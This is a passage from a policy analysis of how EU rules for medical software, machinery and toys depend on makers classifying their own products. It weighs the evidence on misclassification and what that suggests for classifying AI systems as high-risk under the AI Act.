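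COCIR also warns that a company could get a lower class by writing "informs" instead of "drives" in its statement of purpose. Trade associations rarely point out how their own members could exploit a rule, which makes the warning more credible. But it fits awkwardly with the first objection, that nothing can be in class I. If that is right, the milder verb might move a product from IIb to IIa, but the product would still need a notified body. Even that gain is limited, because the highest class applies when a product falls under several exceptions. The choice of verb would matter much more if later guidance placed software that only informs care in a non-serious situation in class I.

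COCIR's alternative has a similar weakness. It argues that an auditor can check whether a professional reviews the output before anyone acts on it and can reject it. An auditor can check this in a given hospital, but the company classifies its product before the hospital buys it, so the class would depend on the oversight described in the company's own instructions. A busy doctor may still accept every result. Under COCIR's proposal, the liver app that the Dutch researchers put in class III would drop to class IIa as long as specialists were supposed to review its score. A notified body would still examine it, but less closely.

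None of this is law yet. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027. In June, member states broadly welcomed the Commission's plan for national authorities to coordinate better on whether a product is a device and which class it belongs in, but several wanted simpler procedures to avoid bottlenecks.

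The revision could also narrow the AI Act's reach. The Commission wants to limit how the Act applies to medical devices, and several member states support this as a way to avoid overlapping rules, according to the Council of the European Union. Even without that change, enlarging class I would shrink the Act's high-risk tier, because AI in a medical device is generally high-risk only if the device needs an outside assessor.

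### The closest match in the AI Act

The unmarked apps most closely resemble AI systems whose providers decide that the Act's list of sensitive uses does not cover them. In both cases the provider relies on a description it wrote itself. The calculator developers' "for reference only" disclaimer serves the same purpose as a line in an AI provider's terms of service that forbids use in recruitment. The Dermanostic dispute is closer to the Article 6(3) exemption, since a provider that claims its system only prepares or forwards information for a human expert makes much the same argument.

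The providers are less alike. Many of the calculator developers were clinicians working alone, and most of their apps came from outside Europe. Recruitment and credit-scoring software more often comes from companies whose customers have lawyers and may ask about compliance before they sign. A rate as bad as one in 74 therefore seems unlikely for AI systems sold to large employers or banks.

However, for most of the devices in the two studies, compliance required only a class I declaration and a technical file, and makers still skipped it. Accepting the high-risk tier would probably cost a provider of hiring software more, so the provider has more to gain from deciding that the software's use is not listed.

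The Dutch study's method would work fairly well for hiring tools under the EU AI Act. Once the high-risk duties apply, a researcher could collect a few hundred tools, classify each one from its sales page and look it up in the EU database. Health apps were easy to check because most were free to download from app stores, and anyone could open them to look for a marking. Business software is often accessible only after a sales call, and its public description may not reveal whether it ranks applicants.

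## Machinery: dangerous machines that makers may check themselves

EU machinery law lists dangerous machines, such as chainsaws, by type. This leaves less room for misclassification than a test based on stated purpose, which lets the maker of a health app change the app's legal class by rewriting its description. Makers of most listed machines may check their own products if they have followed harmonised standards in full. The weak point is that no outsider has to verify their compliance with those standards before sale. A survey of machine manuals suggests that makers' declarations are often wrong, at least about noise. Neither the survey nor Europe's accident statistics show how many of the machines are dangerous.

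### A list of saws, presses and lifts

*Directive 2006/42/EC* (European Parliament and Council, 2006), known as the Machinery Directive, covers products from lawnmowers to automated production lines. It still applies, but the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (European Parliament and Council, 2023), replaces it on 20 January 2027. A Northern Ireland Assembly note written after legislators amended the regulation in July 2026 gives the same date.

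Under the directive, the maker of an ordinary machine assesses its conformity alone. Annex IV lists 23 categories of more dangerous products, including circular saws, chainsaws, metal presses and the lifts that raise cars in garages. Makers of these products may also assess conformity alone, but only if they have applied harmonised standards that cover all the safety requirements for the product. Otherwise a notified body must examine the design or approve the company's quality system.

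A company that builds a table saw exactly as the standard describes can therefore sign its own declaration. If it invents a blade guard that the standard does not cover, it needs a notified body. The company itself decides which case applies. Some of those consulted for the European Commission's *Evaluation of the Machinery Directive* (2018) worried that makers get this wrong by accident, for example by applying one standard when the machine needs several. Standards often refer to other standards, and one respondent said most cost €50 to €200 each.

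The Commission also asked companies which assessment routes they had used over the previous five years. On average, about 80% of assessments were self-assessments of unlisted products, 10% were self-assessments of listed products, and 10% involved a notified body. So makers assessed roughly half of the listed products themselves. These are rough figures from companies that chose to answer.

The new regulation splits the list in two and adds machine learning:

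| Product | Directive, until January 2027 | Regulation, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted, such as lawnmowers | Maker alone | Maker alone |
| 19 listed categories, such as chainsaws, presses and circular saws | Maker alone if it fully applies standards, otherwise a notified body | The same |
| Vehicle lifts, cartridge-operated tools, removable transmission devices and their guards | Maker alone if it fully applies standards, otherwise a notified body | Always a notified body |
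| Safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning | No category of their own | Always a notified body |

### Whether a list of types leaves less room for error

Many entries on the list describe features that an outsider can see or measure. For example, a press for cold metal is listed if workers load or unload it by hand and its moving parts can travel more than 6 mm at more than 30 mm per second. An importer, an inspector or a rival can check this with simple instruments. The maker cannot take the press off the list by advertising it for light work. It could do so by slowing the press to 29 mm per second, but that would change the machine itself.

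A machine's intended purpose still partly determines whether it is listed. Circular saws are listed if they are for cutting wood, meat or similar materials, but not if they are for cutting steel. A steel-cutting saw usually looks different and has a different blade, so a false description of a saw's purpose is harder to sustain than a false statement of purpose in an app's terms of service.

Most of the classification problems described in the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) concern scope, meaning which products the directive covers. Some makers treated partly completed machines as mere components. Some classed all-terrain vehicles as machinery, others put them under vehicle law, and sometimes one manufacturer did both. The directive excluded domestic washing machines unless they had a radio module. The new regulation removes this inconsistency by excluding domestic appliances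 either way. The Commission did not estimate how common such errors were.

A list of dangerous machines also goes out of date. By 2021 several authorities wanted to remove from it machines that they no longer considered especially dangerous and to add others, such as machines with AI safety functions. Makers of unlisted machines resisted, mainly because of the cost of outside assessment.

The Commission seems to have misread the list in Annex IV. To show that listed machines were a problem, it counted 138 machinery products reported to Safety Gate since 2017 and classed 43% of them as Annex IV machines. These were 37 brush cutters, 11 circular saws, 8 vehicle lifts and 4 log splitters. But brush cutters and log splitters are not on the list. Without them, the share is at most 14% (19 of 138), and it could be lower because some of the circular saws may not have been of a listed type.

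If the Commission's staff can make this mistake, a small manufacturer can too. But anyone with a copy of the list can find the error in a few minutes, while finding out whether a searchable CV database secretly ranks applicants takes much longer.

### Why some machines lost self-assessment

Some inspectors and notified bodies told the Commission that makers of high-risk machines should not be able to avoid outside assessment. Notified bodies sell these assessments, so they have a financial interest in requiring them. The Commission cited the Safety Gate reports in support, but conceded in a footnote that it could not find the percentage of non-compliant products or the number of accidents they caused.

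The European Commission had found the same gap in accident records in its 2018 evaluation. These records typically describe the injury, the event and the victim's industry, but not whether a machine was involved, what type it was, or whether the machine or its user was at fault. Accidents among machine operators and assemblers fell by 46% between 2008 and 2013, but the Commission could not attribute the fall to the directive. Manufacturers also had less work after the financial crisis, which would have reduced accidents whatever the law required.

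Trade unions drew the opposite conclusion from different figures. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Machine injuries increase after cut safety checks* reports that machine accidents rose from 75,255 in 2014 to 80,326 in 2019 (7%). This is weak evidence against self-assessment. The directive had already applied for four years by 2014, so both figures come from the same legal regime. Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands together recorded almost 14,000 more accidents in 2019 than in 2014, so the rest of the EU recorded nearly 9,000 fewer. Portugal's number more than doubled, which a change in how the country counts accidents could explain at least as well as worse machines.

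According to the ETUC, the Commission proposed compulsory outside checks for high-risk machines, and a committee of the European Parliament voted against them. Italy also objected, arguing in comments collected by the Council of the European Union that self-assessment with harmonised standards had worked well for many years. It suggested rewriting the list using objective data. Legislators eventually required a notified body for four of the 23 old categories and left the other 19 as they were.

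The regulation also sets out when a category should lose self-assessment in future. The category must present a serious inherent risk, and at least one of four further conditions must hold:

- Harmonised standards or common specifications for the relevant requirements are lacking.
- Similar serious accidents keep happening because of risks that remain after the maker's precautions.
- Makers repeatedly misapply the standards, and inspections have not led to major improvements within a reasonable time.
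- Existing methods of risk assessment are uncertain for a new technology.

Under the third condition, which is unusual and sensible, a whole group of makers can lose the right to self-assess if they perform poorly. The Commission needs data on errors to apply this condition, so the regulation requires member states to submit accident and inspection data every five years, starting in July 2025. The Commission's first report on the data was due a year later. The condition may be hard to apply if national accident records still omit the machine involved.

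### Why machine learning is on the list

A manufacturer normally assesses a machine's risks before selling it. In its 2021 assessment, the Commission argued that this works poorly if the machine keeps learning, because it may later behave in ways the designer never considered. It can also be very hard to trace which data led to a bad decision. According to Parltrack (2021), a website that tracks EU legislation, the proposal therefore treated AI software with a safety function as high-risk whatever the machine's intended use, citing the software's opacity and dependence on data.

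This was a precaution based on how the technology works. The Commission had no accident data to support it, since nobody tracks industrial robot accidents at EU level. The argument is still good, because a company that cannot predict how its product will behave is no longer "best placed" to assess it.

However, the wording may cause trouble, because the regulation applies to systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" but does not define "self-evolving". Suppose a company sells software trained to recognise when a crane is about to tip over. A notified body must assess the software if it keeps learning on the building site. But if the company freezes the model before sale, it can argue that the software is no longer self-evolving. Devices that monitor a crane's load are not otherwise on the list, so the company could then assess the software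 without a notified body.

A frozen model is more predictable, so there is some logic in treating it more lightly, but it can still fail to recognise a situation that was missing from its training data. The interpretation of "self-evolving" also affects the AI Act, which treats AI in a machine as high-risk only if machinery law requires an outside assessor for it. A company that reads the term narrowly could avoid both the outside assessment and the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

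Some frozen systems would stay on the list because they fall under another entry. One such entry covers devices that detect people near a machine. Makers of these devices can avoid a notified body only if standards cover all the requirements.

### What inspectors found

Between 2010 and 2013, authorities in 19 countries carried out about 7,200 machinery inspections a year, according to the European Commission. Sweden averaged 1,904 and Italy 103, although Italy has one of Europe's largest machinery industries. Around three-quarters of the companies consulted had not had a machinery inspection in the previous five years. If inspections were spread evenly, that would mean a company had a 5% to 6% chance of being inspected each year, which would deter the large provider in the earlier example but not the small one. The chance for any particular product is probably lower, because an inspector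 may look at only one of a company's machines.

Inspectors found fault in 6% of cases in Austria and 79% in Denmark. Machines are traded so widely within the EU that the two markets are unlikely to differ this much. The authorities probably chose different machines or judged them differently. Like other surveillance figures, these percentages also count paperwork faults together with safety faults.

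A joint campaign by 13 countries looked more closely at chainsaws and vehicle lifts, both of which were on the list. Inspectors found significantly more technical faults in products whose design a notified body had examined than in self-assessed ones. All the products without technical faults were self-assessed. The Commission reports this result without sample sizes, and the two groups were probably not comparable. Makers who follow the standards in full can avoid a notified body, so those who use one may have more unusual designs or less experience with the standards.

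Legislators later ended self-assessment for vehicle lifts and kept it for chainsaws. The campaign gave them no obvious reason to do either.

### Four out of five manuals

The best figures on makers' documents come from NOMAD, a survey of the noise information in machine manuals. Machinery law requires manuals to state how loud a machine is, so that employers can choose quieter models and protect their workers. *The “NOMAD” Project* (Châtillon and Szyszko, 2013) reports that inspectors and researchers from 14 countries analysed 1,530 manuals from several hundred manufacturers, covering 40 broad types of machine. About 80% of the manuals did not meet the legal requirements.

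The manuals were not a random sample, so the exact percentage is uncertain. Some came from manufacturers and importers, some from users and some from existing databases, and some countries collected only particular types of machine. All the machines had first gone on sale in 2000 or later. Inspectors usually pick what they already suspect, but there is no sign that the researchers chose the manuals this way. If the problem were small, the collection method alone seems unlikely to have produced a figure of 80%.

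Twelve per cent of the manuals had no information on noise, and another 27% had some information but none of the required figures. About two-fifths of all the manuals gave figures but failed in other ways. In 75% of the manuals with figures, a reader could not trace the figures to a measurement method and operating conditions. Where the researchers could judge whether the figures in a non-compliant manual were credible, they found that 64% were not.

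The researchers checked the documents without measuring the machines. A machine's result depended on whether its manual gave the right noise figures, not on how loud it was, so the 80% failure rate doesn't mean that 80% of the machines were unsafe. But the manual is part of what a maker vouches for when it declares that a machine meets all the requirements, so most of these declarations were wrong on at least one point.

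Wrong documents can also lead to injuries. An employer who trusts a false noise figure may buy the louder of two machines and then rely on ear protection. The *NOMAD Phase 2 Report* (Bengtsson Ryberg, Brereton and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which only 60% of workers who depended on hearing protection got any benefit from it.

Listed machines did not do significantly better than others. Châtillon and Szyszko concluded that notified bodies have a negligible effect on noise information. They may be right, but the comparison is a weak test. If the companies' answers to the Commission are roughly accurate, notified bodies examine only about half of the listed machines, so any improvement they made would be diluted.

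The researchers suggested that the failures occurred either because makers did not know the rules or because they did not care, since quieter machines won them no customers and they did not fear inspectors. *Noise emission information*, by KAN, a German commission on safety standards, attributes many of the failures to ignorance. The authorities responded with a guide for manufacturers, but this does not seem to have been enough. The NOMAD Task Force's *Report on the NOMAD pre-market surveillance exercise* (2023) describes a later check of 85 pieces of sales literature and 45 manuals from five countries, which found faults similar to those in the first survey.

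NOMAD measures errors of conformity and not of class, since the noise rules apply to listed and unlisted machines alike.

### Machinery's new place in the AI Act

In July 2026 legislators took machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk regime by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Only the classification rule and a few other provisions of the Act apply to Section B products (see the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke).

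The Commission must instead add the high-risk duties to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from the legislators. According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, these acts have to carry over the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The acts should apply by 2 August 2028.

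EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that makers can rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act until machinery law has its own AI standards. Most of the AI Act standards are still missing, so this is not much help yet. The existing safety requirements for machinery continue to apply in full.

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) presents the trade unions' case against the change. It describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake does not engage. Without a record of what the system did, nobody can tell whether the sensors, the training data or the model failed. Ståhl and Romani fear that the Commission will transfer a weaker version of the AI Act's safeguards, and point out that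 a standard can explain how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one.

The main argument for the change, and the reason legislators gave, was that two overlapping laws would make manufacturers prove much the same thing twice. Ståhl and Romani report that parts of the machinery industry had lobbied for simpler compliance to improve European competitiveness. The laws did overlap, since both would have covered the forklift's braking system. But the unions say the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication. The amended Act also lets the Commission limit duplicate duties for products that remain in Section A, and legislators could have used the same solution for machinery.

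The unions' "two-year limbo" is less dramatic than it sounds. After the postponement, the AI Act's duties for AI in regulated products would not have applied before 2 August 2028 anyway, and from January 2027 a notified body must assess any self-evolving safety system in a new machine. Workers have still lost certainty, because the AI Act's duties would have taken effect automatically in August 2028, whereas the new ones depend on the Commission finishing its work on time and leaving nothing important out.

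### Listing AI systems by type

The AI Act could copy the machinery list by naming functions instead of purposes. An entry might cover any software that ranks job applicants, whatever purpose its documents state. The company with the searchable CV database could then no longer avoid the entry by calling the database a filing system if it ranked results by fit. The Act's bar on profiling already works a little like this, since it depends on what the system does with personal data.

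Such a list would also cover harmless products. If it included all software that compares a CV with a vacancy, a tool that helps applicants improve their own CVs would be high-risk too. General-purpose assistants would be even harder to list, because they can perform most of the listed functions and belong to no particular type. Unlike a chainsaw, software can also change its function after sale, for example when an update adds ranking. Legislators would therefore have to revise the list far more often than they have revised the one for machines.

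A better list would not make declarations more truthful either. A provider could correctly classify its recruitment tool as high-risk and still describe its training data as carelessly as machine makers describe their machines' noise.

The AI entries in the machinery list suggest that suitable types would be difficult to define. Legislators could define a dangerous press by how fast and how far it moves, but for AI they had to refer to how the software behaves internally. An inspector can measure a press in the workshop, but would probably need the maker's files or the code to find out whether a crane's safety system is still learning.

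## Toys: age labels, "not a toy" claims and online sellers

Toy makers decide whether a product is a toy at all and whether it is for children under three. They do not choose a risk class, but these decisions have much the same effect. An inspector can usually check both by looking at the product, which is easier than finding out whether a crane's software is still learning. Toy law also lets authorities disregard a label that does not fit the product. Even so, nobody seems to have counted how often makers get these decisions wrong. The high failure rates for toys mostly concern online sellers outside the EU, many of whom authorities cannot reach.

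### When a maker may assess its own toy

The European Union's *Directive 2009/48/EC* (2009) governs new toys until 1 August 2030, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025) replaces it. Both let a maker assess its toy alone if it has followed harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Under the regulation, a notified body must examine the toy's design in four cases:

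- No standard covers all the relevant requirements.
- The maker has not applied the standards, or has applied them only in part.
- The EU has published a standard with a restriction that affects the toy.
- The maker itself thinks that the toy needs an outside check.

The maker decides whether any of these cases applies. It also writes the safety assessment that identifies the relevant requirements, so if it overlooks a hazard, it may also overlook the need for a notified body.

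The Commission's evaluation of the directive had found that many unsafe toys were still on the market. Legislators kept self-assessment anyway, again arguing that the manufacturer is "best placed" to do it, and focused on stricter chemical limits and better traceability.

### One rabbit, three descriptions

A toy is a product designed or intended for play by children under 14, even if it also has other uses. Toys for children under three must meet stricter rules because children that young explore things with their mouths and are more likely to choke (SGS, *New EU toy guidance 11*, 2023). These toys, and any parts that come off them, must be too large to swallow or inhale.

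Suppose a company makes a plush rabbit with small plastic eyes that come off when a child pulls them. It could embroider the eyes instead, or it could change the packaging:

| Description on the packaging | Rules the company would then follow | May a small eye come off? |
|---|---|---|
| "Suitable from birth" | Toy law, including the rules for under-threes | No |
| "Not suitable for children under 36 months" | Toy law, with a warning that names the hazard | Yes |
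| "Decorative item, not a toy" | General product safety law | No specific rule |

Every row describes the same rabbit, which poses the same danger to a one-year-old however it is described. The middle description resembles under-classification, and the last is a scoping error.

An age warning is appropriate on a construction set for six-year-olds, which needs small bricks that parents should keep away from babies. Such a warning is a way around the rules only if the toy is obviously one that parents would give to a baby.

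The new regulation reduces what a manufacturer can gain from a false age label. The directive limits certain chemicals only in toys for under-threes or toys meant to go in the mouth. From 2030 the regulation will apply those limits to all toys, so the main rules a false label could avoid will be those on small parts.

### How authorities look past the label

The law bases a toy's age group on what a parent or supervisor could reasonably assume from its functions, dimensions and characteristics. The European Commission's guidance on puffer toys (soft, squeezable balls and animals) calls this the decisive factor. It also quotes the main harmonised standard for toys, which treats "soft-filled toys with simple features intended for holding and cuddling" as toys for under-threes. A soft toy rabbit fits that description, so its eyes must stay attached, whatever the packaging says.

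The European Commission's *Revised No 11 Guidance document on the application of Directive 2009/48/EC* contains more detailed advice. An earlier version focused on jigsaw puzzles, dolls and soft toys, presumably because their age groups caused the most trouble. The guidance is not binding. According to the text published by TÜV Rheinland, a testing company, the experts who wrote it may not all support every proposal, and authorities must still decide case by case.

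The 2025 regulation also bans age warnings that conflict with a toy's intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Legislators said they wanted to stop makers from using warnings to get around safety requirements.

"Decorative" claims are about as weak. The regulation excludes decorations only if they are for festivities and have no play value, and play value depends partly on the use a parent could foresee, so calling the rabbit an Easter decoration would not help much. Calling it a collector's item might work better. The regulation excludes products for collectors if they carry a visible notice that they are for collectors aged 14 and over, but it does not define a collector's product beyond examples such as scale models and decorative dolls. The notice should not be enough by itself, because the product must also be for collectors, but a company selling limited-edition plush rabbits could argue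 that they qualify.

The Commission can settle such disputes with a binding decision on whether a product or category of products counts as a toy. But a decision that brings products under toy law normally starts to apply at least 18 months after it enters into force.

No inspection campaign or court case appears to have produced a count of false age labels or false "not a toy" claims. A researcher could produce one without much difficulty by photographing the labels of a few hundred soft toys in shops and checking how many that are plainly for cuddling carry an under-three warning. This would resemble the Dutch study of health apps, with the advantage that the researcher would not need a login to inspect the products.

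### What tests of online toys found

The best-known recent figures come from Toy Industries of Europe (TIE), the toy makers' trade association, which has repeatedly bought toys from third-party sellers on online marketplaces and had them tested. The table combines results from Preschool News' *Toy industry calls for laws to enforce online marketplaces*, The Irish Times' *Dangerous toys made outside EU sold online within the bloc* (2024) and Toy Industries of Europe's *The online toy safety gap* (2025).

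| Year | Toys bought | Marketplaces | Non-compliant | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Almost 200 | 4 | 97% | 76% of those tested |
| 2024 | More than 100 | 10 | At least 80% | 80% |
| 2025 | 70 | 7 | 96% | 86% |

TIE has an interest in bad results because its members compete with these sellers. However, an independent accredited laboratory tested the 2025 toys, and Which?, a British consumer organisation that does not sell toys, reached a similar result in *Over 90% of toys we bought from online marketplaces 'illegal' to sell*. The title refers to sales in the UK. One of the toys that failed for small parts was a soft toy pig, the nearest real equivalent of the rabbit.

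The way Toy Industries of Europe chose its toys is a bigger problem than its motives. In 2025 it bought only unbranded toys and toys from unknown brands, all from sellers outside the EU. It chose some from the first pages of search results and others because they looked identical to toys that had failed in 2024 or appeared on Safety Gate. Such a sample shows that dangerous toys are easy to buy, but it cannot provide a failure rate for online toys, let alone for all toys.

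The rise from 80% to 86% also does not establish a trend, because the 2024 test was not limited to sellers outside the EU, and two random samples of about this size could easily differ by 6 points through chance alone. Spielwarenmesse's *New data* (2025), from the organisers of the Nuremberg toy fair, nevertheless treats the rise as a sign that the EU's efforts have fallen short. More worryingly, several toys flagged in 2024 were still on sale a year later, sometimes from the same sellers, and failed again.

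Official testing has a more neutral sponsor but a similar bias. The European Commission's *Toys from non-EU webshops* describes a campaign in which authorities in several countries agreed on sampling criteria in 2021 and sent plastic toys for children under and over three to a single laboratory. That makes the tests comparable, but the authorities chose sellers they considered a priority for investigation. Counts of Safety Gate alerts are no easier to interpret for toys than for other products.

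None of these results separates misclassification from other faults. Toy Industries of Europe's *Data insights* (2025) lists incorrect warnings as a separate type of fault, but an incorrect warning could be a false age limit or a missing note about the hazard. A seller who has never heard of EU toy law may also break it without having really classified the toy.

### Sellers whom nobody can reach

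Self-declaration depends on an authority being able to find the company that made it. If a shop in Lyon sells a toy, an inspector can ask who supplied it, and the shop has to answer. The inspector can then trace the toy to a manufacturer or importer in the EU, who must produce the toy's technical file on request and can be fined.

If a parent orders a toy rabbit from a seller outside the EU, the seller may ship it directly to the parent. There may then be no importer, because an importer is by definition a company established in the EU. The law requires someone in the EU to be responsible for the toy, but a seller can leave that person's address off the packet or give a false one. An inspector who finds that the rabbit is dangerous then has nobody to ask for its technical file.

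The Irish Times reports that online marketplaces are not responsible for goods sold by third parties. An authority can have a listing removed, but the seller can then post another.

This largely removes the loss in the earlier break-even calculation. Suppose a seller saves €5,000 by skipping tests and design changes, and the worst an authority can do is remove a listing that would have earned another €1,000. The gain is five times the loss, so even certain detection would not deter the seller. More inspectors would help remove dangerous toys from the market but would not give this seller a reason to comply.

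In *TIE, NGOs and industry groups call on EU to close gaps*, Toy Industries of Europe (TIE) and its allies blame platforms' limited duties and the lack of ways to enforce the rules. According to a headline on the page for TIE's *EU toy safety* (2020), TIE and other business groups asked the EU in March 2026 to introduce "deemed importer" obligations before 2028, which would treat a platform as the importer of goods it sells for others. The proposal would suit TIE's members, but it would also solve the problem, because a large marketplace has an address, money and a reputation to lose.

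### What changes in 2030

The new regulation replaces the declaration of conformity with a digital product passport, an online record stating that the toy complies. Buyers can open it through a code on the toy or its packaging. By creating the passport, the manufacturer takes responsibility for the toy. Before the first sale, the company placing the toy on the market must also enter identifiers for the product and itself in an EU registry.

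Customs systems will automatically check that an imported toy has a valid registry entry and that its customs code matches that entry. In principle this covers every declared toy, whereas officers physically check only a tiny share of imports. For the first time, a seller who has done nothing to comply with EU law will therefore have a problem at the border.

But the check only confirms that an entry exists, so a rabbit with loose eyes and a false passport would pass. Under the regulation, neither registration nor release by customs is proof of compliance. The check also relies on a list of customs codes for toys. A seller who declares the rabbit under a code for decorations would presumably not need a passport, which would give sellers more reason than they have now to claim that a product is "not a toy".

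Marketplaces must design their sites so that sellers can display the CE marking, warnings and a link to the passport. Offers of non-compliant toys will count as illegal content under the EU's rules for online platforms. These changes do not make the platform the importer, as TIE wants them to. Toys lawfully placed on the market before August 2030 may stay on sale under the old rules.

### A talking bear

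Suppose a company sells a plush bear with a chatbot that tells stories and answers questions from children aged five and over. The company has followed harmonised standards for the stuffing, seams and battery, and it does its own assessment of the bear. The chatbot could also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk tier, but not because of the self-assessment.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the maker's choice of conformity route does not matter, so the only question is whether the AI is a safety component. The draft and the Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* both give the example of AI that recommends music in a connected toy, which is not a safety component because its failure would not endanger anyone. The bear's maker could make much the same argument about AI that tells stories.

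I think the comparison is weak because a bad song is harmless, while a bear that tells a child that bleach is lemonade could cause serious injury. The draft counts incorrect outputs as malfunctions and includes psychological trauma in harm to health. Under the Act's failure test, it does not matter that the maker sells the bear as entertainment.

The maker can still disagree. Under the draft, the danger must be more than a theoretical possibility, and the Commission's example of mental harm is trauma that significantly affects a person's ability to perform ordinary tasks. The maker can write an analysis that finds such harm unlikely, and no notified body will read it if the maker does its own assessment of the bear. The bear would then stay out of the high-risk tier unless an authority investigated.

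Adding a safety filter could move the bear into the high-risk tier. If the filter is a separate AI system that stops the bear from giving dangerous advice, the filter's purpose is to prevent harm to health, which is how the European Parliament and Council now define a safety function. On a plain reading, that makes it a safety component. A company that wants to avoid the high-risk tier could leave the filter out, or describe it as a way to improve the quality of conversation. The final guidelines should address this perverse result.

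Toy law would only partly fill the gap. The 2025 regulation sets no specific requirements for hazards from AI, on the grounds that AI toys must comply with the AI Act. If the high-risk duties do not apply, the main remaining safeguards are the general rule that toys must not endanger children and the maker's own safety assessment, which must consider children's particular vulnerabilities and, where appropriate, risks to their mental health.

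### Age labels and stated purposes

A warning that a cuddly rabbit is unsuitable for children under three is much like a clause in an AI provider's terms of service that forbids use in recruitment. Both are easy to add and leave the product unchanged. Toy law handles this better because inspectors compare the label with the toy itself, whereas for the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act they mostly compare the provider's documents with each other.

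The AI Act could borrow the parent test by asking what an employer would reasonably assume a tool is for, given what it does. The test would work for a CV database that visibly sorts applicants by fit. It would help less if the ranking were hidden, and hardly at all with a general-purpose assistant, because an employer could reasonably assume the assistant is for almost anything.

Online toy sellers are a looser parallel to AI providers. Parents buy cheap toys from sellers they know nothing about, but a bank is unlikely to buy credit-scoring software that way. A small employer, however, might well pay for a cheap recruitment tool by credit card without asking where the provider is based, and no customs system would check whether the tool was registered.

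## How AI systems have been classified so far

No provider has yet had to classify an AI system under the AI Act's high-risk rules, so there are no official decisions to check. Researchers have instead tested how well people apply the rules when their answers have no consequences. In one test, specialists misclassified about a third of the systems whose risk tier was supposed to be obvious. In New York City, employers decide for themselves, with real consequences, whether a law on hiring algorithms covers them. Few of them published the audits the law requires, but many of the missing audits could be due to ignorance rather than evasion.

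### Sixteen specialists and eight systems

In *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2024) directly measured how accurately people classify AI systems. Sixteen people who worked in AI-related fields, seven of them with a legal background, sorted short descriptions of eight systems into four tiers: prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk (where the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI) and minimal-risk. Participants received the relevant parts of the draft Act beforehand. Each classified four systems from their own reading, then the other four using a decision tree of 20 questions. The researchers rotated the systems so that eight people judged each one with the tree and eight without it.

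Four of the systems were supposed to be obvious, because the draft itself discussed them: a spam filter (minimal-risk), a chatbot (limited-risk), a system that recognises patients' emotions (high-risk) and one that identifies political protesters from a distance (prohibited). The published percentages correspond to these counts for the obvious systems:

| Participants | Right without the tree | Right with the tree |
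|---|---|---|
| 7 with a legal background | 10 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| 9 others | 11 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| All 16 | 21 of 32 (66%) | 23 of 32 (72%) |

Participants gave only two more right answers with the tree, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also all used it second, after practising on four systems. *Tough Decisions?*, a shorter report on the same experiment by Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, acknowledges that this learning could have influenced the results.

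Without the tree, the lawyers misclassified four of 14 obvious systems, or 29%. People with no stake in the answer can evidently make mistakes at about the same rate as the providers in the invented example at the start, who missed 30% of the high-class products, a pattern that looked suspicious. The two rates measure different things, though, because the lawyers' errors could fall in any tier.

One of the "obvious" answers is doubtful, though. Almost half of the people who used the tree put the system for recognising patients' emotions in the limited-risk tier, which the researchers counted as wrong. But Hanif and colleagues also list emotion recognition among the later changes to the high-risk list, so participants who worked from the draft may have had good reason for their answer. Counting it as correct would raise the score for people who used the tree to a little over 80%.

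The other four systems came from publications that described them as complicated, and for two of them the researchers accepted either of two tiers. The researchers therefore measured only agreement, using Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa but works for more than two people. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before they draw tentative conclusions. On these four systems, the lawyers reached 0.20 without the tree and 0.12 with it. Some lawyers would have banned a tool that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, because they counted repeat offenders as a vulnerable group. Others considered it an ordinary high-risk tool for law enforcement.

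A real provider should do better than these participants, who spent about a minute and a half on each system and had only a one-sentence description of it. Several asked for details such as the system's purpose and the data it used. A provider knows its product and can spend weeks on the question. The decision tree also required participants to decide first whether the system could significantly harm fundamental rights and EU values, and much of their disagreement was about this. For most stand-alone software, the final Act starts from a list of uses, which should be easier to apply.

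In another respect the test was too easy, because the 2021 draft had no Article 6(3) exemption and nobody had to decide whether a task was "narrow" or "preparatory".

### Practitioners classifying their own systems

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, used the final text of the AI Act, including the exemption. They built an online questionnaire that led users through the classification steps, and 78 employees of a global company with more than 100,000 staff tried it. Most or all of them applied it to real systems they knew from work, which is a more realistic test than using one-sentence descriptions.

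Eleven people used the tool first, while researchers watched. Of those who answered a follow-up question, only half agreed that they felt confident using it on their own. The other 67 participants used it unobserved, and 21 of them (31%) reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question about whether EU product law requires an outside assessment. To answer it, a user has to know which of about 20 product laws apply to the system and the assessment rules in each.

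These results measure difficulty and confidence, not accuracy. Nobody compared all 78 results with a correct answer, and someone who found the questions easy may still have misread them. Schnitzer and colleagues saw some participants make mistakes in the observed sessions, but they give no count. Several participants answered the questions about banned practices based on how their system might be misused instead of its intended use, which would raise the risk classification. Others struggled with the term "safety component", which machinery law and the AI Act define differently. An engineer who knows the machinery definition could apply the wrong one without noticing.

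The company's business probably explains why product law caused so much trouble. The 11 systems in the first phase included software that detects fights on trains, controls for heating and ventilation, and several factory tools, but none for hiring, credit or benefits. A start-up that sells recruitment software would rarely have to deal with rules on lifts or pressure equipment, and would worry more about the exemption. It would also have no colleagues in other departments to consult, unlike the large company, although the study's participants did not consult theirs.

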